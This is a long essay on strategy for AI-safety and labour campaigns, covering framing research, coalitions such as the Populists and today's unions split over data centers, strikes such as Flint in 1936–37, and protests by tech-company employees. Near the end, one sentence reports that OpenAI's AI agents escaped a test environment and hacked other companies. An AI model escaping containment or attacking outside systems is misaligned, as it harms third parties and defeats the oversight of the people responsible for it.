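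In a partial exception, people in the second experiment who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Reading five headlines in one sitting is far less exposure than years of press coverage, and the experiments measured only the concerns of individuals. Legislators have limited time, so a bill about extinction could still displace one about hiring software even if voters cared about both.

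### Concrete harms and the wrong remedy

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that groups worried about extinction respond to these results by talking about jobs and children instead. They hope the resulting rules will later help against catastrophic risks too. For example, anger about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. The researchers, several of whom work for organisations that want stronger AI policy, admit that such a campaign might instead achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots.

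Leicht thinks that sort of drift is likely. Politicians have many ways to satisfy voters who want AI regulated without making AI much safer. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths and see what was working, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. The right demand also keeps changing, and Leicht argues that a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Leicht prefers narrow groups that represent a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned on child sexual abuse material. Such groups also lead with concrete harms, but they want the remedy for its own sake.

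American drug law offers a mixed precedent. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on the prices and market power of drug companies, and proposed making them license their patents to competitors. His bill was in trouble until the summer of 1962, when newspapers reported that an American regulator had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Within months, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. This went beyond the scandal, which was about safety. But the law left out the patent proposal and did little about prices.

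After a scandal, legislators may pass a measure that goes beyond the scandal itself if somebody has already drafted it and they can see a connection. A requirement to test chatbots before release might pass this way after a child's death. A limit on the most powerful systems that companies use internally would be much harder to pass, because it has little to do with the death.

How much this objection matters depends on what the organisers want. A union that campaigns about jobs and wins severance pay has got something its members need, but an AI-safety group that wins the same thing has spent its effort on a problem other than its own. The group may also lose trust if supporters discover that jobs were never its main concern, since Benford and Snow expect a frame to weaken when a group's conduct visibly contradicts its claims.

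### Jobs and power as rival frames

The claim that "AI will take jobs" makes clear who would be harmed but not who is to blame. A customer-service worker replaced by a chatbot could blame the employer that bought it, the company that built it, or their own failure to learn other skills. People are also not always angry at whoever they blame. Benford and Snow describe a survey of Dutch farmers who held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at their own government.

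The remedies for displacement are easier to name, but most of them bind employers rather than AI companies, so an AI company could support retraining, notice periods and severance pay without giving up any control over its products. An announced layoff readily creates urgency. For the country as a whole, however, "AI will take jobs" is still largely a forecast, and a campaign that predicts mass unemployment by a certain year will have to explain itself if the prediction fails.

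The claim that a few firms will hold too much power has a much clearer culprit, because the firms and their chief executives are well known and much of the public already distrusts them. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* describes a British survey in which around six in ten people expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large corporations, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly. A former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," according to *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults.

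People can agree on who is to blame and still disagree on the remedy. Breaking up the companies, taxing them and taking them into public ownership would all address the complaint, but each has different supporters. The related *UK AI Compass* found that the voters abandoning Britain's Labour Party were the ones most worried about AI. Those who had given up on the political system tended towards Reform UK, on the populist right, while those who thought somebody could still fix it tended towards the Greens. A campaign against a handful of Silicon Valley companies might please both groups at first, then lose one or both when it proposed specific legislation.

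The power frame is weakest on urgency, because people are not notified when power becomes more concentrated. It may also be a hard message to sell. Of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, inequality was the closest to it, and inequality scored poorly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 were more receptive. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. That advice may not apply to a campaign about monopoly, because the survey experiments behind it tested messages about bias in AI. They involved 7,867 American adults and ended in March 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. Inequality and bias are also different complaints from corporate control.

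An activist quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* wants AI to resonate as something that affects people's material lives, "not as this abstract tech thing over there". The Teamsters made their 1997 campaign resonate in this way by blaming a powerful company for a problem with jobs. Benford and Snow report a hypothesis from research on West German protests that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups if people find the connection between the problems plausible.

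UPS workers could easily connect their grievances to the company, because it set their hours and paid their wages. An AI developer usually sells its program to another firm, which then decides whom to dismiss. A campaign that wants displaced workers to direct their anger at the developer has to explain why the developer shares the blame and what it should do differently. The campaign could demand, for example, that the developer publish which jobs its customers are replacing, or pay into a fund for the people who held them.

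## Building coalitions between groups with different interests

Groups that blame the same company often want different things from it. They can still form a coalition, in which separate organisations act together on a shared demand and keep their own aims. A coalition that lasts usually has a demand that benefits every member. It has a way to settle disputes, since members will disagree about tactics and about whether to accept an offer. It also gives members something to lose by leaving, because the company will try to buy off one of them.

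Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a new building, and a city council will refuse permission only if both the residents and the electricians' union object. The company can offer the electricians work worth $5 million, after which the residents have no bargaining power. The residents might have accepted $5 million too, so each group has a reason to settle before the other does. A promise not to settle separately will hold only if each group would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from the company's offer. The electricians might hesitate to break it, for example, if they needed the residents' votes for a school-building programme the following year.

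In January 2012 the Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), a construction union, quit the BlueGreen Alliance, a partnership of unions and environmental groups. It left because other members of the alliance opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which LIUNA's members expected to build. The union lost little by leaving, since it kept its contracts and its place in the AFL-CIO.

### Farmers and the Knights of Labor

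In the 1880s American farmers and industrial workers tried to form a national coalition. It began with cotton farmers in Texas, many of whom bought their supplies on credit from a merchant who charged more than the cash price and took a claim on the crop. The price of cotton fell from about 11 cents a pound in 1881 to less than 5 cents in 1894, so a $550 debt that would have taken about 5,000 pounds of cotton to repay in 1881 took more than 11,000 pounds in 1894. The Farmers' Alliance, which Texans had started in the 1870s, set up cooperatives to buy supplies and sell cotton in bulk.

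The Farmers' Alliance and the Knights of Labor shared an opponent in the railroads, which charged farmers for freight and employed many Knights in their yards. When the Knights struck against Jay Gould's lines in March 1886, some local Alliances sent the strikers food. William Lamb, an Alliance organiser, called on farmers to support a Knights' boycott, but the Alliance's state president publicly disowned the call. That August, after the strike had failed, Alliance delegates voted 92 to 75 for a list of demands that opened with legal recognition of trade unions, and part of the losing side set up a rival Alliance.

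In December 1889, leaders of the Farmers' Alliance and the Knights of Labor met in St. Louis and agreed to lobby Congress together for changes to money, land and railroad policy. The agreement was easy to make because it did not oblige farmers to honour a strike or workers to pay more for food. It also came after the Knights had lost most of their members, and the growing American Federation of Labor stayed out.

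### The cotton pickers' strike of 1891

The Southern Farmers' Alliance admitted only white people. Black farmers in Texas founded the Colored Farmers' National Alliance in 1886, and its leaders later claimed more than a million members, a figure that historians doubt. Both organisations wanted cheaper credit and lower freight rates. But in 1890 they took opposite sides on a bill that would have helped Black men in the South vote by having federal officials supervise elections.

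Their economic interests also differed, because many members of the Colored Alliance picked cotton for wages on white farmers' land. In 1891 planters agreed to pay no more than 50 cents per hundred pounds picked. R. M. Humphrey, the white minister who ran the Colored Alliance's national office, called a strike for September to demand a dollar. Leonidas Polk, president of the white Southern Alliance, advised farmers to leave cotton in the fields rather than pay more than 50 cents.

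Almost nobody struck, and some of the Colored Alliance's state leaders opposed the plan, partly because their members included farmers who hired pickers. In Lee County, Arkansas, a small group led by Ben Patterson went from plantation to plantation urging pickers to stop work. After strikers killed a plantation manager, a white posse hunted them down and killed more than a dozen people. The Colored Alliance soon fell apart. The two Alliances had cooperated against railroads and merchants, but that cooperation gave them no way to settle a dispute in which one side employed the other.

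### The Omaha Platform and the merger with the Democrats

Members of the Alliance, the Knights and smaller groups then founded the People's Party, whose supporters became known as Populists. On July 4, 1892, its delegates adopted a platform in Omaha, Nebraska. They called for government ownership of the railroads, a graduated income tax, unlimited coinage of silver to put more money in circulation, and federal loans to farmers who stored their crops in public warehouses.

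The delegates also backed shorter working hours and condemned the private detectives whom employers hired against strikers. They did so in separate resolutions, which they described as the sentiment of the convention and not part of the platform. The party therefore adopted the farmers' demands as policy but only expressed support for several of the wage earners' demands. Samuel Gompers wrote that year that the party consisted mainly of farmers who employed others, and that wage earners could cooperate with it but should not merge into it.

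James Weaver, the Populist candidate for president in 1892, won just over a million votes, or 8.5% of the total, and 22 electoral votes, all from western states. In New York and Pennsylvania, where much of the industrial workforce lived, he got about 1% of the vote. In Georgia, the Populist Tom Watson told Black and white farmers, "You are kept apart that you may be separately fleeced of your earnings." Southern Democrats responded with ballot fraud, violence and warnings that a divided white vote would put Black people in power.

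In 1896 the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan and adopted the Populists' demand for free silver, but not their demands for public railroads and crop loans. The Populists had to choose between splitting the silver vote and giving up their own presidential candidate. They nominated Bryan too, with their own choice for vice-president, Tom Watson, and so could no longer use their main threat of running against the Democrats. For many southern Populists, this meant joining the party that had cheated them at the polls.

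Free silver suited farmers better than factory workers. Putting more money into circulation would raise crop prices and make debts easier to repay, but factory workers would pay more for food and could not count on matching raises. The AFL's conventions endorsed free silver anyway, but Gompers kept the federation out of the campaign. Bryan lost every state in the industrial Northeast, and the People's Party dwindled. Two of the party's demands, the income tax and the direct election of senators, became part of the Constitution in 1913.

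### Unions and data centers

American unions now have a similar conflict. Data centers provide construction workers with paid work. Mills Rodrigo reports that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. Jacobin cites an industry survey in which about a third of data-center construction was union work, roughly three times the rate for construction as a whole. A carpenter or electrician whose union has no projects is usually unemployed, so a two-year pause in data-center construction could cost some of them two years' pay.

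On March 11, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions. According to NABTU (2026), the company committed to supporting TradesFutures, a non-profit that prepares people for union apprenticeships. The announcement included no funding amount or number of union jobs. The partners also agreed to work together on policy, labour standards, safety and "project entitlement", the process of getting permission to build. A firmer commitment followed in April, when NABTU signed a labour agreement for the campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan. About 700 union tradespeople were working there by the summer.

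In return the companies get allies whom local politicians respect. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) describes union officers encouraging members to attend county hearings in their work clothes. Fortune (2026) reports that unions also lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and against proposed Illinois standards that would have required data centers to supply their own energy. By October, according to Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026), the electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoriums. The United Association (2026), the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, accused a New Jersey congressman who supported a national moratorium of "pandering to extreme activists and special interests".

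Some union members who build data centers are less enthusiastic about the work than their officers. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine locals that build them and heard complaints about conditions and lost power on the job. An electrician on an Amazon site near Silicon Valley was working 58-hour weeks. In Columbus, Ohio, where data centers make up 60% of one local's work, an apprentice said the sites had almost no fully qualified electricians to train newcomers. Nine locals are a small sample, and Labor Notes is a publication for union activists who are often critical of their leaders, but the complaints give opponents of data centers issues on which they could offer these workers support.

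Stephen Lerner, a veteran of the Justice for Janitors campaign, argues in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that very large projects caused part of the long-term decline in construction union membership. About 80% of American construction workers belonged to a union at the end of the Second World War, and 11% do now. When unions built the Washington, D.C., Metro in the 1970s and 1980s, the project absorbed their members, and non-union firms took over the ordinary work they had left. Erlich (2026), in *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, likewise advises the trades to keep organising instead of treating the data-centre boom as a solution. Both may be right about the next twenty years, but electricians with mortgages to pay still have good reason to want data-centre jobs now.

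Office workers' unions are concerned with what data centers are used for. In August, Don Slaiman, an official of an electricians' local in the Washington area, urged the public in *The New York Times* to welcome data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), answered that labour should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. National Nurses United has endorsed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction until Congress passes safeguards. The flight attendants' union wants a slowdown but has not formally endorsed the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

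The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) falls in between. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared with Sanders at an event for the bill in April and, by the AFT's account, warned bluntly about unregulated AI. But in May she told reporters that the union wanted safeguards rather than a moratorium and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. The AFT also runs an AI training academy for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lois Weiner, a teacher and union activist, told Truthout (2026) that leaders had made such decisions without an informed debate among members. The record contains no evidence linking the money to the union's position on the moratorium, and a union that expects its members to use AI has its own reasons to want them trained. One AFT affiliate, the American Association of University Professors, supports the moratorium.

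The AFL-CIO had to write a policy for all its member unions. *Resolution 7* (2026), which delegates easily passed at the June convention in Minneapolis, commits the federation to campaign for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a duty on employers to bargain over new technology. On data centers, it calls for union labour throughout construction and operation, and for owners to pay their fair share of energy and water costs, but leaves fair taxation to be worked out state by state. It does not call for a pause, which leaders at the convention told Axios they opposed (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

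The resolution includes each side's demand but does not settle their dispute. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said it fell short. The federation has little power to impose more because its member unions can leave, as the Teamsters and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) did in 2005. The SEIU did not return until 2025.

### Terms that both sides could accept

Standards for data centers come closest to a compromise. In August LIUNA (2026) praised an executive order by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, as a national model, and said that growth could not come at the expense of workers or communities. Residents would gain if such rules kept their electricity bills down, and LIUNA's members would still have construction work. But in Illinois some unions opposed standards too when they thought the rules would drive projects away. Standards for water and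 power also don't protect office workers whose employers replace them with software that runs in these data centers.

*Jacobin* suggests that the building trades demand more from AI companies, including job protection and a share of the profits. The trades have some leverage, because data centers need skilled electricians and many communities now refuse the projects. *Labor Notes* reports that one developer in Maryland offered $110 million for local schools and amenities and still could not get its plans through, but also that a few top construction-union officers have begun to compromise. Electricians who held out for protections for insurance clerks would need something in return, because they would bear the cost of any delay while the clerks got most of the benefit. Office workers' unions could, for instance, support laws that reserve data-center construction for union labour, on the condition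 that the trades do not settle alone.

Groups could also unite around a demand unrelated to construction. Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing-home workers and directs WorkFour, told Truthout that unions should pay for research into which demands appeal to workers across many trades, and gave a four-day week and dividends from AI as examples. A shorter week could appeal to both an electrician on a 58-hour schedule and a clerk worried about layoffs. But it would take years to win, while county councils vote on data centers every month.

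Nelson's more modest proposal is to bring all the unions together to discuss how AI affects each of their industries, which would at least give them a place to settle disputes. At present both camps dismiss the conflict as a false choice. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler defends building by calling it a false choice to set workers against communities, while the AAUP, the professors' association, "rejects the false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight" in support of a pause.

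### AI-safety groups and popular causes

AI-safety groups have far fewer members than the unions and cannot stop work at a construction site. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In the article, Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with groups that have power of their own. He expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to draw much larger crowds. He sees these issues as symptoms of one problem, that a few unaccountable executives and investors are gaining too much power, and says that people worried about extinction have been fighting the same problem from another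 angle.

John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at his office, a company is building a data center behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman thinks safety groups should approach such a family about all three concerns. PauseAI US insists that members accept its proposed solutions, which protects its demand but rules out many possible allies. For example, an electrician who wants safer chatbots for her children may not want to halt the training of the systems her data center will run.

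Leicht expects the more popular causes to take over the coalition, because corporate greed, bias and inequality are easier to campaign on than loss of control over advanced AI. People who join for those reasons will gradually decide what the movement asks for. Something like this happened to the Populists, whose programme of public railroads and crop loans shrank to free silver once they joined a larger party. McCoy replies that Congress will pass some law on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape it. Safety groups also have little to lose in public priority, given how poorly messages about extinction do in tests. This reply addresses the fear of losing votes better than the fear of wasting effort, because a group can help to pass a law and then find that it doesn't cover catastrophic risk.

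Leicht's second concern is credibility. Legislators listen to safety researchers partly because they seem to be careful experts, and few outsiders can tell a research institute from a protest group that uses the same vocabulary. Sherman's career offers some evidence for this. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. The centre quickly distanced itself, which suggests that organisations consider such damage serious but can limit it.

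The same worry applies to public support. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht credits pressure from the populist right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it worked because politicians believed the anger was genuine. If wealthy donors had visibly paid to organise the pressure, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured.

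Events since Leicht made that argument in 2025 have weakened it. By August 2026, 75% of Americans in one series of surveys opposed data centers, a shift of 61 points in twelve months according to Erlich. Residents had also organised without waiting for AI-safety donors. Politicians can hardly dismiss opposition on that scale as the work of a few funders. But safety groups that join now will be junior partners in a movement that already has its own demands, which makes Leicht's fear of a takeover more plausible.

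In a small example of cooperation, 40 organisations sent Congress a letter about workers and AI in May 2026, led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. The signatories included the SEIU and Encode, the youth group that Leicht admires. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, signed shortly afterwards (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Signing a letter takes little effort, and this one concerned labour's priorities. Unions would show a stronger commitment to the coalition if they later signed a demand such as independent testing of the most powerful models. Legal protection for AI company employees who report dangers might be an easier start, since unions already defend whistle-blowers.

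### How environmentalism became partisan

Leicht also warns that a popular movement would politicise AI policy and make it chaotic. Politicisation would do the most damage in Congress if the parties took opposite sides, though Leicht does not say they would. American environmentalism did split the parties in this way. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0, and a Republican president signed a major expansion of it in 1990. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, passed with no Republican votes.

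AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* attributes the change to people's choices. In the 1980s and 1990s, environmentalists worked closely with Al Gore and other Democrats but neglected rising Republicans who might have been interested. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units, rather than on greenhouse gases, and exempted favoured industries. Congress never enacted the tax, and Republicans campaigned against it before winning the House in 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that the administration backed in 1997, had no chance in the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against its main terms.

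Environmental groups also took on their allies' causes, adopting liberal positions on unrelated questions and reliably endorsing Democrats. AI Impacts points out that more people agree with a group about pollution than about all of pollution, abortion and the Middle East. As a result, laws became harder to pass and presidents reversed each other's policies, while environmentalism became no more popular. AI Impacts acknowledges that fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks drove much of this, and warns against drawing too much from one movement. American parties also moved apart on many other subjects in those years, so a more careful environmental movement might have become partisan anyway.

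This history supports Leicht's warning about taking on many causes, but gives little support to the idea that popular campaigning was to blame. Around 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and both parties voted for environmental laws in the years that followed. AI Impacts finds that local issues, such as smog in Los Angeles or a proposed nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, produced alliances across party lines. The movement became easier to tie to one party when it turned to climate change, a global problem. AI Impacts therefore advises AI-safety campaigners to recruit as widely as they can, befriend politicians in both parties, and keep quiet about other issues.

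Residents' groups are safer allies than national unions for a safety group that wants to stay out of party politics. Data centers have opponents in both parties, and in the summer of 2026 the Republican governor of Texas paused new grid connections for them while his state carried out an audit. Union members vote for both parties too, but their leaders mostly work with Democrats, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, who wrote the moratorium bill, are among the best-known figures on the American left. A safety group could support the audit in Texas and a nurses' campaign over hospital software in Massachusetts without endorsing either ally's other views. Such limited partnerships would keep the group out of party politics, but they would also give the Texans and the nurses little reason to campaign for the group's own demand.

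## Strikes and refusals to work

A coalition can agree on a demand and still have no way to make a company accept it. Workers can pressure the company by stopping work, which residents and safety groups cannot do. Whether a strike succeeds depends on how much the employer loses each day and how long the strikers can hold out.

At a hypothetical insurance company, 1,000 claims clerks bring in $1 million a day and cost $200,000 a day in wages. If they all strike, the company loses the revenue but saves the wages, so it loses $800,000 a day. The clerks want a raise that would cost $20 million over the life of their contract, and their savings and strike fund will last 40 days. Waiting for them to give up would cost the company $32 million, so it does better to grant the raise. If their money would last only 20 days, waiting would cost $16 million, and the company would do better to refuse.

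In Erik Olin Wright's terms, the $800,000 a day reflects the clerks' structural power, while the strike fund comes from their associational power. A union can try to increase either, for example by striking in the week after a hurricane, when many claims arrive, or by borrowing from other unions to sustain the strike for longer.

The economist John Hicks pointed out in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that two sides who knew all these figures could settle without a strike and avoid its cost. Many strikes therefore begin because one side misjudges how long the other will last. Employers also sometimes hold out at a loss because giving in might encourage the next group of workers to strike.

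### The Flint sit-down strike

In 1936 General Motors was the largest manufacturer in the world, with 69 car plants and a pre-tax profit of $284 million, according to American Heritage's *Shut The Goddam Plant!*. By late December the United Automobile Workers (UAW) had signed up about a tenth of the company's workers in Flint, Michigan. Most joined in secret, because General Motors had paid detective agencies nearly $1 million in two and a half years to find union supporters. National unemployment was about 17%, so the company could easily have replaced semi-skilled workers. When Flint workers tried an ordinary strike in 1930, police broke up the picket line.

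The workers' advantage was their place in production. Murray and Schwartz (2015) explain in *Moral Economy, Structural Leverage, and Organizational Efficacy* that General Motors often relied on a single plant for a part that many of its cars needed. Fisher Body No. 1 in Flint made every Buick body and vital parts for Pontiacs and Oldsmobiles, and a Fisher plant in Cleveland made essential parts for every Chevrolet. More than 75% of the company's production depended on those two plants.

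In April 1935, striking workers in Toledo, Ohio, shut the only plant that made transmissions for Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Within ten days, 17 plants with 32,000 workers were idle. General Motors offered higher wages and agreed to deal with the union, but it also threatened to move the work elsewhere. By the end of 1936, according to a union organiser from the plant, the company had taken 1,500 jobs out of Toledo.

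The Flint strikers had to keep the machinery in the plant as well as stop it. On December 30, 1936, two days after the Cleveland plant stopped, workers at Fisher No. 1 saw the company loading dies, the heavy tools that stamp sheet metal into body panels, onto freight cars. They occupied the plant that evening, and others occupied the smaller Fisher No. 2. By staying inside, they kept the dies in Flint and replacement workers out, and the police could not scatter them as they had scattered the pickets of 1930. An occupation also needed few people, and at the lowest point there were 90 strikers inside Fisher No. 1 and 17 inside Fisher No. 2.

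On January 11, General Motors turned off the heat at Fisher No. 2, and its guards stopped the strikers' evening meal at the gate. Police then attacked with tear gas and later with guns. The strikers drove them off with fire hoses and steel door hinges, but 13 people on the strikers' side were shot. Frank Murphy, a Democrat who had become governor ten days earlier with labour's support, sent in the National Guard. Governors had often used the Guard to break strikes, but Murphy used it to prevent further violence while he pressed the two sides to negotiate.

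Murphy disapproved of the occupation as an invasion of property rights, but he did not send troops to remove the strikers when a judge ordered them out on February 2. He did hint that he might block their food if the union made no concessions. The day before the order, the union had staged a fight at a bearings plant to draw away the company's guards, then seized the plant that made all of Chevrolet's engines.

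General Motors had planned to build 224,000 cars in January but built 60,000. In the first ten days of February it built 151. The company was rich enough to survive a long shutdown, but its customers could still buy cars from Ford and Chrysler.

Under the seemingly modest settlement of February 11, General Motors took the strikers back without penalty and agreed not to deal with any other workers' organisation for six months in the 17 plants that had struck. The settlement left wages and working conditions to later talks. The UAW still grew from about 20,000 members before the strike to 400,000 by mid-October, according to Damage's *Breaking the Hard Ground* (2025) and Murray and Schwartz's figures. The Supreme Court contributed to this growth in April 1937 by upholding the Wagner Act, which protected the right to organise. In 1940 a majority of workers in 48 General Motors plants voted for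 the union.

The sociologists Murray and Schwartz warn that a single strike cannot show which of several possible causes was decisive. Still, the strike would probably have failed without Murphy, since a governor willing to storm the plants could have ended it in January. Sit-down strikes did not last as a tactic, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers could dismiss workers who took part. In a later book, *Wrecked* (2019), Murray and Schwartz argue that American carmakers also reduced their dependence on single plants so that strikes would be less able to stop production.

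### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

Air traffic controllers looked much harder to replace than car workers, because full training took years. On August 3, 1981, nearly 13,000 of them went on strike for a $10,000 raise, a 32-hour week, and full retirement benefits after 20 years. *More Than a Labor Dispute* (Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz) puts the cost of the union's demands at $770 million, against a government offer of $40 million. As federal employees, the controllers had no right to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired more than 11,000 of them.

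The strike initially grounded about 35% of commercial flights, according to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figures in Airways. But the agency had made detailed plans. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers staffed the system, some working 60 hours a week. Airlines halved their peak-hour flights at major airports, and pilots kept a closer watch for other aircraft. Traffic was back to 75% of normal within two days, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, and about 80% of flights were soon running as scheduled.

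More than 45,000 people applied to the FAA's training school within four weeks. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that 1,763 signed up in the first five hours in New York City alone. The government could wait for new people to train because its emergency staff could keep most planes flying in the meantime.

The government could also wait out the strike, because airlines and passengers bore much of the cost of cancelled flights and had no rival air traffic system to turn to. If the controllers had won, other federal employees would have asked for similar terms, so the government had reason to resist even if doing so was expensive. The union, meanwhile, faced fines of about $1 million a day.

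The outcomes also depended on the government, not only on whether the strikers could be replaced. In 1937 a sympathetic governor declined to enforce a court order against the strikers, whereas in 1981 the strikers worked for the government that Reagan led. Still, Reagan would have found it much harder to fire the air traffic controllers if flights had stopped.

Private employers learned from the controllers' defeat. Since 1938, American law had let them permanently replace workers who struck over pay, but they had seldom done so. On the public radio station KENW (2021), the historian Joseph McCartin described a 1982 manual from the Wharton business school that urged managers to study the defeat. He has estimated that employers used permanent replacements in about one in 75 major strikes before 1981 and one in seven during the following decade.

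The labour scholar Harley Shaiken, quoted by Butterworth and colleagues, says employers later found striking janitors harder to replace than the air traffic controllers. The janitors' skills were much more common, but the janitors had allies in other unions and in their communities. The controllers relied on their skills alone, and even the pilots did not support them.

### Protests at Google

A strike by insurance clerks hurts their employer but may barely affect the AI developer whose software threatens their jobs. The researchers and engineers who build AI systems are best placed to put direct pressure on AI companies. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes their bargaining power to high demand for a small supply of talent.

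OpenAI's staff showed that power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Their position was unusually strong because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman to return. Many employees owned shares that would have lost value if the company fell apart.

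A company's leaders and investors usually oppose employees who challenge its business. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, although managers had hoped much larger ones would follow. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies.

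On November 1, 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out to protest the company's handling of sexual misconduct, including a reported $90 million exit payment to an executive accused of it. The executive denied the accusation. A week later, Google stopped forcing employees with harassment claims into private arbitration, and in 2019 it ended forced arbitration for other disputes too. It did not meet the organisers' demand for an employee representative on its board. Two of the best-known organisers left in 2019 after accusing managers of retaliation, which Google denied.

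By 2024 Google had become less tolerant of protest. In April, employees held sit-ins at two offices against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week, and kept the contract. The promise about weapons, the most important result of the Maven protest, lasted less than seven years. Google removed it from its principles in February 2025, citing competition between countries over AI.

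In Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine attribute employers' harder line on activism to a change in the labour market. Until about 2022, an engineer who felt mistreated could quickly find another job, so companies offered perks and tried to appear progressive. Then interest rates rose, companies laid people off, and some executives set out to curb activism among their staff. Tan and Redwine think organising was perhaps at its lowest in 2024 and early 2025 and has since begun to revive, mostly over AI.

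Their account fits the timing, but the protests differed in other ways. The Maven letter had thousands of signatures, while the sit-ins involved a few dozen people. Google also had much more money at stake in the Israeli contract. Microsoft, in the same tighter labour market, made a partial concession in September 2025. It cut off certain services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company had recently fired several employees who protested about its work for Israel, so the newspaper's evidence may have mattered more than their protests.

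A full strike by software engineers may also cause little immediate disruption, because the software they have already written keeps running for a while without them. Much of the work they withhold is on future products. In November 2024 about 600 technology workers at *The New York Times* struck in the week of the presidential election, when the newspaper's website would be busiest. The strike was well organised, but Jacobin reports that it failed to disrupt operations.

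### Letters signed across companies

If one company gives up a contract, a rival can take it, as happened with Project Maven. AI company employees have since tried to act together across companies. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. They asked their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

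The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter accused the government of playing on each company's fear that its rivals would back down. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A public list of names helps, as McAlevey's petitions do, by letting people see who else is willing. The letter did not bind the companies' managers, and TechRadar reported that both firms were negotiating over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

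*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was a larger effort. It appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies developing advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later.

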